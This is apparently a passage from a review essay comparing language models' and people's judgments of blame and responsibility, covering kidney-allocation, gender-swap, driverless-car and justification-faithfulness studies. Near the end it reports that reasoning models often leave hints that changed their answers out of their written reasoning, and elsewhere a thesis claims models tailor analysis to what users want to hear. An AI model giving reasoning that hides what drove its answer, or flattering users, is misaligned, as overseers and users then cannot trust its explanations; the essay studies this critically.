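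Nobes and colleagues object that this design usually leaves out negligence. In one study they discuss, Yasawan people in Fiji judged accidental harms more severely than attempted ones, and the researchers concluded that Yasawans give more weight to outcomes than to intentions. In one of the study's stories, a man at a crowded party trips and bruises the eye of someone sitting down. Nobes and colleagues suggest that Yasawans may instead be stricter about clumsiness and think the man should have watched where he was going.

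Researchers would face the same ambiguity with a language model. If it blamed the cook for the accidental death, its judgment might reflect the death itself or an assumption that she hadn't checked the mushrooms. To find out which, they could add a version in which an expert has inspected every mushroom and told her they are all safe. If the model then blamed her no more than the cook at the ordinary dinner, its earlier judgment probably reflected an assumption of carelessness. If it still blamed her more, the death itself would be the likelier explanation.

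## Reasons, obligation and capacity

The last steps of the path model concern the agent's reasons if the harm was intentional, and the agent's obligation and capacity to prevent it if it was not. Some of the best evidence on how language models treat reasons comes from stories about lying, and some of the best evidence on capacity from stories about patients whose habits damaged their health.

### The same lie for different reasons

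In one of the deception stories that Almeida and colleagues gave to models, a woman asks someone whether her son is well. That person knows he isn't but wants her to believe he is. In the first version, the woman is dying and asks a doctor, who knows that her son has died and that she would want the truth. The doctor is busy and doesn't want to comfort an upset patient. In the second, the doctor knows she will die within the hour and wants her to die peacefully. In the third, she is recovering from a heart attack and asks her sister. Her son has only broken a leg, but the sister knows the news would kill her. Most people call the lie forbidden in the first version, permissible in the second and obligatory in the third.

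There were three such stories, each with three versions. GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96 and Gemini Pro's at 0.82. When people mostly thought the lie was forbidden or merely permissible, GPT-4 gave the majority's answer every time. But both models called the obligatory lies obligatory less often than people did. Almeida and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have steered GPT-4 away from approving of deception, though they had no data to test this.

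The correlation hardly reflects this reluctance. The researchers scored forbidden as 0, permissible as 1 and obligatory as 2. Suppose people's averages were 0, 1 and 2, and a model's were 0, 1 and 1 because it never called a lie obligatory. The two sets of averages would still correlate at 0.87, even though the model would allow the sister to kill the patient by telling the truth.

The stories also differ in more than the speaker's reason. The third version has a different speaker, different news and a life at stake, and only the first says that the woman would want the truth. GPT-4 may have responded to her wishes or the consequences instead of the motive. Researchers could isolate the motive by writing about two doctors who both know that the woman will die within the hour. One would lie to spare her, and the other would lie to get to lunch. Researchers would also need to ask about blame,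 because someone can think that both doctors were allowed to lie and still think worse of the second.

In real disputes, the reason for an action usually comes from the person accused of wrongdoing. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how changes to a narrator's account of a conflict affected models' verdicts. Self-critical language made models blame the narrator more, and self-justifying language also tended to increase blame. It is sensible to be somewhat suspicious of people who defend themselves, but a model should still lower its blame if the defence contains a good reason. Comparing models' verdicts on "I did nothing wrong" and "I was stopping a thief" would show whether they do this.

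### What a patient could have known

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on stories about two patients who need a kidney when only one kidney is available. The patient who doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B drinks heavily, takes drugs, smokes or eats badly, which can contribute to kidney failure. Seven models ran both with and without written reasoning, which gave 19 configurations, and each configuration answered every version of the stories ten times. The human answers come from an earlier study by Chan and others.

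In the first set of stories, Patient A gets the kidney because of Patient B's habit. People and models rated how responsible Patient B was for three things, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Patient B's responsibility for | People | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.66 | 3.91 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.55 |

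Across all 19 configurations, models' average rating of responsibility for the habit was 4.43, almost exactly the same as people's. If the patient had given up the habit after the diagnosis, both models and people rated them less responsible for not getting the kidney, by 0.89 and 0.79 points respectively, but hardly changed their ratings of responsibility for the habit itself.

The second set of stories varied what the patients knew when they chose whether to take up the habit. They either knew that it could cause kidney failure, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and had no easy way to find out. In all these stories, Patient B has since given up the habit and has the same prospects as Patient A. The table shows agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The middle column is derived from the other two and the models' average over all three versions.

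| Statement about Patient B | Models: knew | Models: could easily have known | Models: could not easily have known | People: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would be unfair to decide by the habit | 5.30 | 5.3 | 6.21 | 3.90 |
| Responsible for the habit | 6.38 | 5.9 | 3.87 | 5.95 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.07 | 4.5 | 2.08 | 5.17 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 3.82 | 3.4 | 1.45 | 4.84 |

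People's answers barely depended on what the patient knew, so the table gives only one average for them. Their ratings of fault varied by 0.61 points between versions, and their other ratings varied by less. The models' ratings of fault fell by more than two points, and their ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure fell by three.

The language models' judgments therefore fit the path model, in which capacity includes foresight, better than people's judgments did. People's indifference is also surprising given Cushman's results, in which the agent's beliefs affected blame more than anything else. One possible explanation is that the stories mention only the risk to the kidneys. People may have assumed that any smoker knows about lung cancer, and that someone who accepts one serious risk can't complain much about another. Researchers could test this with a habit that has no other known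 dangers.

People's answers about responsibility for the habit make more sense than the models', though, because a smoker who has never heard of the risk to the kidneys still chose to smoke. People's ratings varied by only 0.03 points, while the models' fell by 2.51. Not knowing the risk is a good excuse for the illness, and the models seem to have applied it to the habit as well, unless they took "responsible" to mean something closer to "blameworthy".

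### Patients who received bad advice

Hosseini and colleagues added versions in which another person, an AI agent or an unspecified third party had told both patients that the habit did not cause kidney failure. The models rated these patients within 0.2 points of those who had no easy way to find out. The source of the advice changed the ratings by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. There are no human answers to compare with these.

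Bad advice is a better excuse when it came from a credible source and was hard to check. A patient who trusted a doctor has a better excuse than one who believed a stranger at a bar. The stories don't specify how credible the adviser was or whether the patients could easily have found the right information elsewhere, so the models gave their ratings without these details. The ratings therefore don't show whether the models would excuse someone who ignored a warning printed on every packet because a chatbot had contradicted it.

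### Who should get the kidney

In the second set of stories, people and models also chose who should receive the kidney. Among people, 67.6% chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B, and the rest preferred to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of their replies. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those without it. But Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time, and GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B in about a fifth of its replies.

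Hosseini and colleagues call this a judgment-consequence gap, because the models rate Patient B as responsible but don't allocate the kidney accordingly. In two of the three versions, though, the models rated Patient B clearly less responsible for the illness than people did, so part of the gap is a difference in judgment. The fairest comparison is the version in which the patients knew the risk, because the models rated responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.07, close to people's average of 5.17. They still gave the kidney to Patient A in only 24.2% of replies, so the difference in judgment doesn't explain the whole gap. When the patients had no easy way to find out about the risk, that share fell to 7.5%.

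The models also seem more reluctant than people to say that Patient B is at fault. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the word "fault" explains this, because the models had been more willing to call Patient B responsible for not getting the kidney. But the two questions used different scales and came from different sets of stories. As a share of each scale, the models' average was 48% for responsibility when Patient B had given up the habit, and 47% for fault when the patients had known the risk. So the models' answers hardly changed with the wording, at least in these similar stories, while people's averages rose from about 54% to 64%.

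The preference for deciding at random depends somewhat on how the researchers asked. Each conversation contained all the versions of the stories, as in the human study. When the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, the models chose the random option 64% of the time, down from 83%. The researchers also tried other names for this option with five of the models. "Flip a coin" and "leave it to chance" were about as popular as "decide randomly". When the option was "decline to choose", the models still picked it 59% of the time, so some of their preference may be reluctance to choose between patients rather than a belief in equal chances.

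Written reasoning made the models judge Patient B more harshly. In the first set of stories, it raised ratings of Patient B's responsibility for the kidney failure by 0.36 points on average, and for not getting the kidney by 0.56. Five of the seven models that ran both ways showed an increase, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly changed or became slightly more lenient. Reasoning also raised the share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. That increase came mostly from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose Patient A in 32.8% of replies without reasoning and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose share fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five models chose Patient A at most 5% of the time either way, so their choices could hardly have moved further from people's.

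### A failure or a principle?

Hosseini and colleagues call the models' refusal to favour Patient A a consistent commitment to equal treatment, but they also say that the models have a deficit in turning moral knowledge into action. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a model that is acting on a principle doesn't have that deficit, even if most people reject the principle.

Arguably, a model fails when it identifies Patient B as responsible but still recommends a random draw. One patient must go without a kidney, and if Patient B knowingly took a risk that led to the shortage, it seems fairer for Patient B to go without. A random draw gives Patient A an even chance of dying to protect Patient B from the results of Patient B's own choices. People who wouldn't normally ration treatment by blame might still accept blame as a tie-breaker, since the patients are otherwise alike.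 A doctor who sees the model identify Patient B as responsible may also assume that its recommendation takes this into account, and so misunderstand why it recommends a random draw.

But someone can be responsible for drinking without deserving to die for it. The guidelines on scarce treatment that Hosseini and colleagues cite emphasise doing the most good, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off. The patients in the stories have the same needs and prospects, so on those principles each should have an equal chance. Doctors are also badly placed to judge how freely a patient took up a habit, especially when addiction or poverty was involved. Always favouring Patient A makes a past habit decide who lives, when a random draw would also break the tie and give both patients a chance.

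The second argument is stronger, at least for medical treatment. Saying that someone brought about their own illness is a claim about the past, and it doesn't commit anyone to a view about who should get a kidney. People seem unsure about the connection. Although two-thirds chose Patient A, their average answer to whether this would be unfair was 3.90, almost exactly neutral. The models' answers are at least as coherent, since they chose at random and said that deciding by the habit would be unfair.

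The models' written explanations mostly fit this reading. Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 replies in which five of the configurations rated Patient B highly responsible but still decided at random. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged the responsibility and set it aside for the sake of fairness. But the researchers identified these explanations mainly by searching for keywords, and almost any defence of a random draw will mention fairness. The models' choices are better evidence. Hosseini and colleagues report that an earlier study by Dickerson and others found that models rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in age, general health or number of dependents. So models will choose between patients on some grounds, but mostly not because one of them is to blame.

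Deciding at random would be an error if someone asked a model what most people would do. It would also be harder to defend outside medicine. If either a careless tenant or a careful neighbour had to pay for the dented car, almost nobody would toss a coin to decide who. A model that judged the tenant responsible and then proposed a coin toss would fail to connect responsibility with its consequences. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the gap would persist in legal cases, where responsibility normally brings liability.

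### Thinking of what someone could have done

To judge whether the tenant could have prevented the accident, an onlooker has to think of things she could have done, such as moving the pot indoors or wiring it to the railing. The more good options come to mind, the less excusable the accident looks. People tend to consider only a few familiar options, while language models produce broader lists of a different kind.

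*Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* (Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger) compares people who thought of an agent's options themselves with people who first considered a list written by a language model. Those who considered the model's list blamed the agent more. The paper attributes this to the kind of options on the lists, not just to people reading options instead of inventing them. Giving a third group a list written by other people could test this explanation. If that group blamed the agent as much as the group with the model's list did, reading someone else's suggestions would be enough to explain the effect.

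Suppose the owner of the dented car asks a chatbot what the tenant could have done, and it suggests a safety net, a heavier pot and a weekly inspection of the railing. The owner may then blame the tenant more, even if the chatbot says nothing about blame. That would be fair if she could reasonably have thought of these precautions herself. But the chatbot wrote its list knowing what went wrong, while she would have had to think of the precautions before the accident. Readers of such a list could therefore make the same mistake as people who judge a risk in hindsight.

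### Drivers and their employers

Safety researchers have long worried that investigators blame the individuals in an accident and neglect employers, road designers and regulators, who may have been better able to prevent it. They call this victim blaming, even when the individual is a driver who took a risk. *Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for this bias with 144 road-safety scenarios. The scenarios varied factors such as the driver's risky behaviour, the severity of the injury and the purpose of the trip.

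For each scenario, Oguz asked the models how to prevent such accidents, then who was primarily responsible. Nearly 90% of their suggestions concerned the wider system instead of the individual driver. But when the driver was on a personal trip, the models always held the driver primarily responsible. When the driver was making deliveries for a company, they named the company 69% of the time.

Oguz concludes that the models lack consistent principles and adapt their analysis to what the user seems to want to hear, but the results could have other explanations. Someone can think that a driver is mainly responsible for a crash and still recommend a safer road, because the best way to prevent future crashes may not involve that driver. The path model also gives a reason to treat delivery drivers differently from drivers on personal trips, since a delivery driver's employer has a duty to set safe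 schedules and the power to change them.

More worryingly, the models may blame companies whether or not they did anything wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing a company that sets impossible deadlines with one that limits hours and pays drivers to take breaks. A model that blamed both equally would be reacting to the mere presence of an employer. Oguz's percentages also come without human answers to the same questions, so they can't show whether the models blame drivers too much or too little by human standards.

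### Duties, orders and other excuses

Yu and colleagues included stories in which one person supervises another, such as a parent and child or a researcher and student, and others in which someone gives an order. Models had more trouble with these than with ordinary stories, which involve no such relationship. GPT-5 mini's rankings of who was most responsible had an average correlation with the two psychologists' rankings of 0.65 in the ordinary stories, 0.33 in those about supervisors and 0.30 in those about orders. The other eight proprietary models showed a similar drop. The figure for supervisors is less reliable because those stories have only two people, so a ranking can only be right, wrong or tied.

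The models also did poorly at matching psychologists' exact ratings of responsibility in the supervisor stories. None of the 32 models matched them more than 52% of the time, while a program that always gave the same answer would have matched them 60% of the time. Models did much better on blame in the same stories, where GPT-5 mini matched 67% of the ratings and such a program would have matched 29%. Models may be able to tell how much a supervisor is to blame for a student's mistake but have trouble judging how much the supervisor must answer for it.

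Yu and colleagues asked models to consider the relevant factors before answering: intention, freedom from pressure, foreknowledge, ability to prevent the harm, and duty. This raised average accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.9%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did slightly better, at 43.1%.

Yu and colleagues also looked for these five factors inside five small models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether, for example, the person in the story had a duty to prevent the harm. They then shifted the activations toward or away from what the classifier associated with duty and checked whether the verdict became harsher or milder. Duty and deliberate action had the most consistent effects, changing verdicts as expected in all five models. Freedom from pressure also changed verdicts as expected in all five, but only at some layers. The effects of foreknowledge varied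 between models, and the practical ability to prevent the harm had the least consistent effect.

That last result might mean that these models give little weight to what a person was able to do, or that the classifier found ability harder to detect and so gave the researchers less useful guidance. The result also comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the ones people usually consult. The experiment shows that a signal resembling duty can change a verdict, but it doesn't show how much less a model blames someone when a story says they had no duty.

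The stories can't show whether coercion itself works as an excuse either. In the stories about orders, a person's rank determines how freely they acted, so a milder verdict on the soldier could reflect either the pressure he was under or his low rank. To separate the two, researchers could write about a junior employee who damages a machine because her manager threatens to fire her, and another who does it because her manager mentions that it might save time. Only the pressure would differ, since both employees would have the same rank and knowledge and do the same thing.

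Age raises a similar problem. The stories about families test blame for both a child who makes a mistake and the parent, but not for an adult who makes the same mistake, so a model that blames the child less may be responding to the child's age or to the presence of a parent who should have been watching. To separate the two, versions of a story could have a pot fall when a four-year-old, a fourteen-year-old or a forty-year-old leans on it with nobody else at home. The same story could test incapacity with one tenant who falls against the pot during her first seizure and another who has had many seizures and has stopped taking her medicine. A model that excused both tenants equally would be responding to the word "seizure" without accounting for what the second tenant could have done to prevent hers.

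## The influence of who is being judged

Age can affect how much blame someone deserves for knocking over a flowerpot, because a four-year-old can't foresee what an adult can. Gender alone has no bearing on fault, so a language model that blames a male tenant more than a female one for the same dented car is making an error. Alicke's account predicts similar errors in people, because on that account observers more readily blame someone they dislike.

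### Changing one word

Researchers look for such errors with a swap test. They hold the act, the state of mind and the outcome fixed, change one detail, such as "he" to "she", and compare the model's verdicts on the two versions.

Some verdicts will change whatever the detail is, because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. But the four models also disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when they received exactly the same text again. (Retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which is harder to put down to chance.)

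The direction of the changes is therefore more informative than their number. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of stories and changes its verdict on 12. Chance is a good enough explanation if six changes favour women and six favour men, but not if 11 favour women and one favours men.

### The gender of both people in a conflict

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of blame. It used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault. The last two columns give the factor by which each change multiplied the odds of blaming the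 writer.

| Model | Verdicts that changed | Changes favouring women | Writer becomes a woman | Other person becomes a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | 0.65 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | 0.48 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 6.3% | 64% | 0.74 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 19.1% | 64% | 0.91 | 2.7 |

All four models blamed female writers less, but the gender of the other person, whom the models weren't judging, mattered much more. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will be worth the rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was his boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

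The multipliers make the effect look larger than it usually is. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance of blame to 90% but a 1% chance to only 8.5%, and most of the posts were clear cases. Across both kinds of swap, GPT-5 mini changed its judgement in favour of women more often than against them, and the difference was 4.8% of all comparisons. That would still affect many people if a company used such a model to settle complaints.

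Changing one person's gender can also turn a gay couple into a straight one, or make readers imagine a larger difference in physical strength. If models were reacting to either change, making the other person a woman should have had different effects for male and female writers. The effects were about the same, so neither explanation seems to account for much of the result.

The comparison with people is weaker. Psychologists have long found that people rate women more favourably than men on social and moral qualities, which is the "women are wonderful" effect of the title. However, the forum's readers voted only on the original posts, so we don't know how often a swap would have changed their verdicts. In the cases where a female counterpart led a model to blame the writer, readers had blamed the writer more often than they did across all the posts. In some of these cases, the swap may have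 corrected a verdict that was too lenient.

### Fairness and attribution

Other swap tests measure judgments that are related to blame but distinct from it. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, started with 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard." They made 26 variants of each by changing the pronoun, using a name or adding a phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models from six families classified each of the 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair.

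The researchers compared groups of variants using the statistical parity difference, which is simply the difference between two proportions:

$$\text{SPD}(A\to B)=P(\text{fair}\mid B)-P(\text{fair}\mid A)$$

An SPD of −0.10 means the model called the sentences in group B fair 10 percentage points less often than those in group A.

| Change | Grok 4 Fast | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman to man | −0.093 | −0.140 to −0.024 |
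| Non-binary person to man | −0.295 | −0.295 to −0.006 |
| Singular to plural | −0.031 | −0.102 to 0.025 |
| "You" to third person | 0.123 | Up to 0.363 |

Models tended to favour non-binary people over women, and women over men. They were also less likely to accept a claim addressed to "you" than one about a third person. Some of Grok's figures are doubtful. The reported changes are 0.190 from woman to non-binary person and −0.295 from non-binary person to man, which implies −0.105 from woman to man, not the reported −0.093. Two of Grok's figures are also the same size as those for Llama 3.1 8B, so one set may be a copying error. The direction of the difference between women and men is more reliable, because every model favoured women.

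The wording may explain part of the effect. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can suggest that being a man is part of the reason for the raise, which makes the claim sound entitled. "He deserves a raise" doesn't suggest this, so comparing only "he" and "she" would be a cleaner test of gender. The results also concern who deserves a benefit, not who is at fault for a harm. Fernandes and colleagues collected no human judgments of the variants.

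Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, studied attribution, which means how people explain success and failure. They built 140,000 prompts from 400 templates about people of different genders, races, religions and nationalities. In one, a person fails to qualify for a mathematics competition, and the model chooses between too little practice, weak ability, unusually hard questions and bad luck. The score for each person is

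$$d=(p_{\text{effort}}+p_{\text{ability}})-(p_{\text{difficulty}}+p_{\text{luck}})$$

where each $p$ is the probability the model gives to that explanation. A positive score means that the model mostly credits or faults the person, and a negative one that it mostly points to circumstances.

Raj and colleagues conclude that the three models they tested favour dominant groups, giving marginalised people less credit for success and more responsibility for failure. Their detailed results are more mixed. When the prompt described only one person, the models tended to attribute the success of both white and Black men to circumstances, and gave Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women more personal credit than men from the same groups. They also tended to hold French and German people, among others, responsible for their own failures. Gender made the largest difference, but not always in the same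 direction.

The score doesn't show whom a model blames, because it combines effort and ability. A student can be responsible for practising too little but not for lacking talent, according to Weiner's test of controllability. If a model attributed a man's failure entirely to laziness and a woman's entirely to lack of talent, both would score 1, although only the man would seem to be at fault. Raj and colleagues could measure blame more closely by reporting effort separately. They collected no human answers, so the results don't show whether the models are more biased than people.

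### Human drivers and driverless cars

Researchers have measured how both people and language models assign blame when a machine replaces a person. In a 2022 experiment by Liu and Du, 325 Chinese participants read about a driver who shared control of a car with an automated system. Either the driver or the system caused a crash that killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the system and its manufacturer somewhat more than they blamed the driver.

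Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, gave the same story to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. They then wrote a new story, which the models could not have seen in training, and gave it to both models and 259 people. In it, a car suddenly changes lanes, and either a supermarket's delivery driver or its fully automated vehicle swerves to avoid the car and kills a pedestrian. The table shows average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

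| | Original story: human / machine | New story: human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.42 / 7.92 | 5.24 / 6.73 |
| GPT-4 | 8.30 / 9.01 | 3.80 / 6.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | No clear difference | 5.35 / 6.38 |

In the new story, people blamed the machine 1.49 points more than the human driver, and GPT-4 blamed it 2.92 points more. The standardised effects (0.59 for people and 3.05 for GPT-4) exaggerate this difference because GPT-4's answers varied less. GPT-4's gap was larger because it blamed the human driver less than people did, while blaming the machine almost exactly as much. Calling this a stronger bias against machines is therefore a little misleading.

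The two questions also differed in more than whether a human or a machine was driving. The question about the human crash referred only to the driver, while the question about the machine crash referred to "the automated driving system and its manufacturer". A manufacturer has months to test its software for sudden lane changes, while a driver has about a second to react. On the path model, it's reasonable to blame the party with more capacity to prevent the harm. The comparison would be fairer if the first question referred to the driver "and the supermarket that trained him".

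Another experiment by Chu and colleagues supports this objection. They used four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, and asked about the car without mentioning its manufacturer. GPT-4 still rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's. But it rated the car as less responsible in two of the four stories, and GPT-3.5 did so in all four. The models often explained that a car has no intentions and that its developers share responsibility. In earlier research by Hidalgo and colleagues, American participants had judged driverless cars to be more responsible than human drivers for the same accidents, and the cars' actions to be more intentional.

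Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with newer models. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed on the original story, it would be unwise to guess how current models would answer.

### Emotions and unrelated events

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, changed the feelings of the person in each situation. "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting" became "Feeling joy, I am buying…" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying…". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Four people did the same for 100 of the situations.

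The table shows results for four of the models. The last column comes from a second test, in which each group contained two reasonable claims and two unreasonable ones, with the same emotion added to all four. A reversal means the unreasonable claims received the higher average rating.

| | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Reversals: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
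| Qwen 3 8B | 1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| People | 0.20 | 0.25 | |

The often-quoted figure of 20% comes from one small model, and the effect was slight in the two most capable models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, because negative emotions slightly raised people's ratings. This is only suggestive, because the study had just four human raters. One of them showed the models' pattern, and the effect of negative emotions ranged from −0.26 to 0.85 points across the four.

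The emotions are also relevant to the act. Some of the edited sentences began "Out of anger", which supplies a motive, and remorse suggests that someone knows they did wrong. Remorse raised the models' ratings, while relief tended to lower them. A model that treated pleasant words as good and unpleasant ones as bad would have done the opposite. It would also have shifted the ratings of all four claims in a group by about the same amount, which can't reverse their order.

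Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested details much less connected to the act. They put short passages about, say, a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions. The largest effect came when models were asked what they would do themselves in scenarios with a clearly right choice. Unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of making that choice by more than 30 percentage points. But neutral passages lowered it too, and in no model did unpleasant passages lower it by more than a little over 10 points beyond that, so much of the effect came from adding any text at all.

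Unpleasant passages also made the small models harsher towards other people. Qwen3-4B was over 15 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. In longer conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, which test blame more directly, Gemma 3 4B became 4.45 points more likely to say that everyone was at fault. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change in either task.

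Asking models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Written reasoning reduced the effect on choices of action but didn't remove it. In one case, the unpleasant passage, which was designed to be irrelevant, described a roommate who didn't value cleanliness. Qwen3-4B's written reasoning treated the passage as relevant because the experience might have put the user in a bad mood, which might influence the decision.

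Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which disgusting smells or images made people disapprove more of gay marriage, and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Those experiments used different questions, and critics dispute their validity, so they don't show how much a foul smell would change people's verdicts on the same conflicts.

### Does dislike inflate blame?

Alicke predicts that disliking a person increases blame and also makes the person seem to have had more control over the harm. This is more specific than predicting a general sensitivity to irrelevant details.

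The gender results fit the first part fairly well if sympathy for the victim can work in the same way as dislike of the culprit. When Sharma and colleagues asked models further questions, making the other person a woman could change whether a model judged her sympathetic, reasonable, harmed or in need of protection. But the relationship between these answers and the verdicts varied by model. The results also don't show whether the answers or the verdicts came first, since a model that judges that the woman suffered more harm has an ordinary reason to blame the writer more.

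The results for driverless cars fit Alicke's account less well. GPT-4 judged the car's action more harshly but as less intentional, whereas someone looking for grounds to blame should see it as more intentional. The human results are also hard to reconcile with the account. Liu and Du's participants felt worse about the machine's crash than the driver's, but those who read the new story felt equally bad about both and still blamed the machine more.

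Emotion can accompany a harsher judgment without distorting it. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models and 1,159 adults could pay to punish someone for treating a third party unfairly. Models that reported stronger negative emotions punished more, and asking models to report an emotion increased punishment. However, the unfairness had prompted those emotions, which is closer to Weiner's view that the judgment comes before the anger. The experiment also measured punishment rather than blame.

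A better test would make the tenant unpleasant in a way unrelated to how she looks after her flowerpots. In one version she could laugh at her neighbour's singing, and in another she could praise it. In both, an inspector should have found her railing and pots secure the day before the accident. Researchers could then ask, in separate conversations, how careful she was, how far she caused the accident and how much she was to blame. If a model rated both tenants equally careful but blamed the mocking one more, that would match the first part of Alicke's prediction. If it also rated her as more of a cause, that would match the second part.

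## Whether written justifications match what moves the verdict

Chatbots usually give reasons for their verdicts. The owner of the dented car, asking who was at fault, may trust the answer because the reasons sound right. A justification is faithful if the reasons it gives are the factors that changed the verdict. It is unfaithful if it leaves out a factor that mattered, such as the tenant's gender, or cites one that made no difference.

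### Testing a justification

To test whether a model's justifications are faithful, researchers change one factor at a time and measure how much the verdict shifts. They also ask for a justification with each verdict and count how many give that factor as a reason. They then check whether the model cites the factors with larger effects more often.

Suppose a model rates the tenant's blame from 1 to 9, with these invented results:

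| Factor | Effect on blame | Justifications citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (the pot hits a child or the pavement) | 3 points | 10% |
| Intent (she throws it or drops it) | 1 point | 90% |
| Duty (she is the tenant or a guest) | 0.5 points | 60% |
| Weather | 0 points | 0% |

Anyone who read only the justifications would think that the model cared mostly about intent, when the outcome mattered three times as much.

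The correlation between the two columns depends heavily on which factors the researchers include. For the first three rows it is −0.84. Adding the weather raises it to −0.18, and adding two more details that the model neither uses nor cites, such as the day of the week and the colour of the pot, raises it to 0.13. These additions would make the model look more faithful even though it is no more open about the outcome. Reporting each factor's effect and citation rate is safer than summarising them with a correlation.

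Researchers also have to decide when a justification counts as citing a factor such as the outcome. "A child was hurt, but I judge her only by what she meant to do" mentions the outcome but denies that it mattered. Classification is harder when a justification cites carelessness but the model judged the tenant careless only because a child was hurt. Carelessness was a real step in that judgment, but the justification leaves out that the model inferred it from the injury. Researchers could remove this ambiguity by stating in every version of the scenario how careful the tenant was.

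### What people can say about their own judgments

People don't always know what moves their verdicts either. Cushman, Young and Hauser tested this in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), using pairs of stories that differed in one factor. For example, in one story Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that his body will slow a runaway boxcar and save five people. In the matching story, Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar, and pulling it drops a man in front of the boxcar as a side effect.

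Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers then showed them some of the pairs of acts they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. An explanation counted as adequate if it named a real difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. The effects below are averages over six pairs.

| Principle | Effect on ratings | Adequate explanations |
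|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions | 0.89 | 81% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 0.46 | 32% |
| Harm through physical contact is worse | 0.47 | 60% |

The last two principles, contact and harm as a means, affected ratings about equally, but people could explain their judgments about contact nearly twice as often. A principle's influence is therefore a poor guide to whether people can state it. When the stories differed in whether harm was a means, people were unsure how to justify their ratings in 22% of explanations and denied any moral difference in 17%. Others said they had clicked the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story.

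This is a useful baseline for models only if they do the same task. Participants saw both stories side by side, with a reminder of which act they had rated as more permissible, so they only had to explain the difference. A chatbot that justifies a single verdict has no second story to compare it with. Cushman and colleagues asked about permissibility rather than blame, which people might be better or worse at explaining.

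### Hints that models don't mention

A simpler version of the test uses a factor that should have no effect. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and found that these biases changed the models' answers but were never mentioned in the written reasoning.

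In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. The usual measure is

$$\text{acknowledgment rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it includes what influenced the answer.

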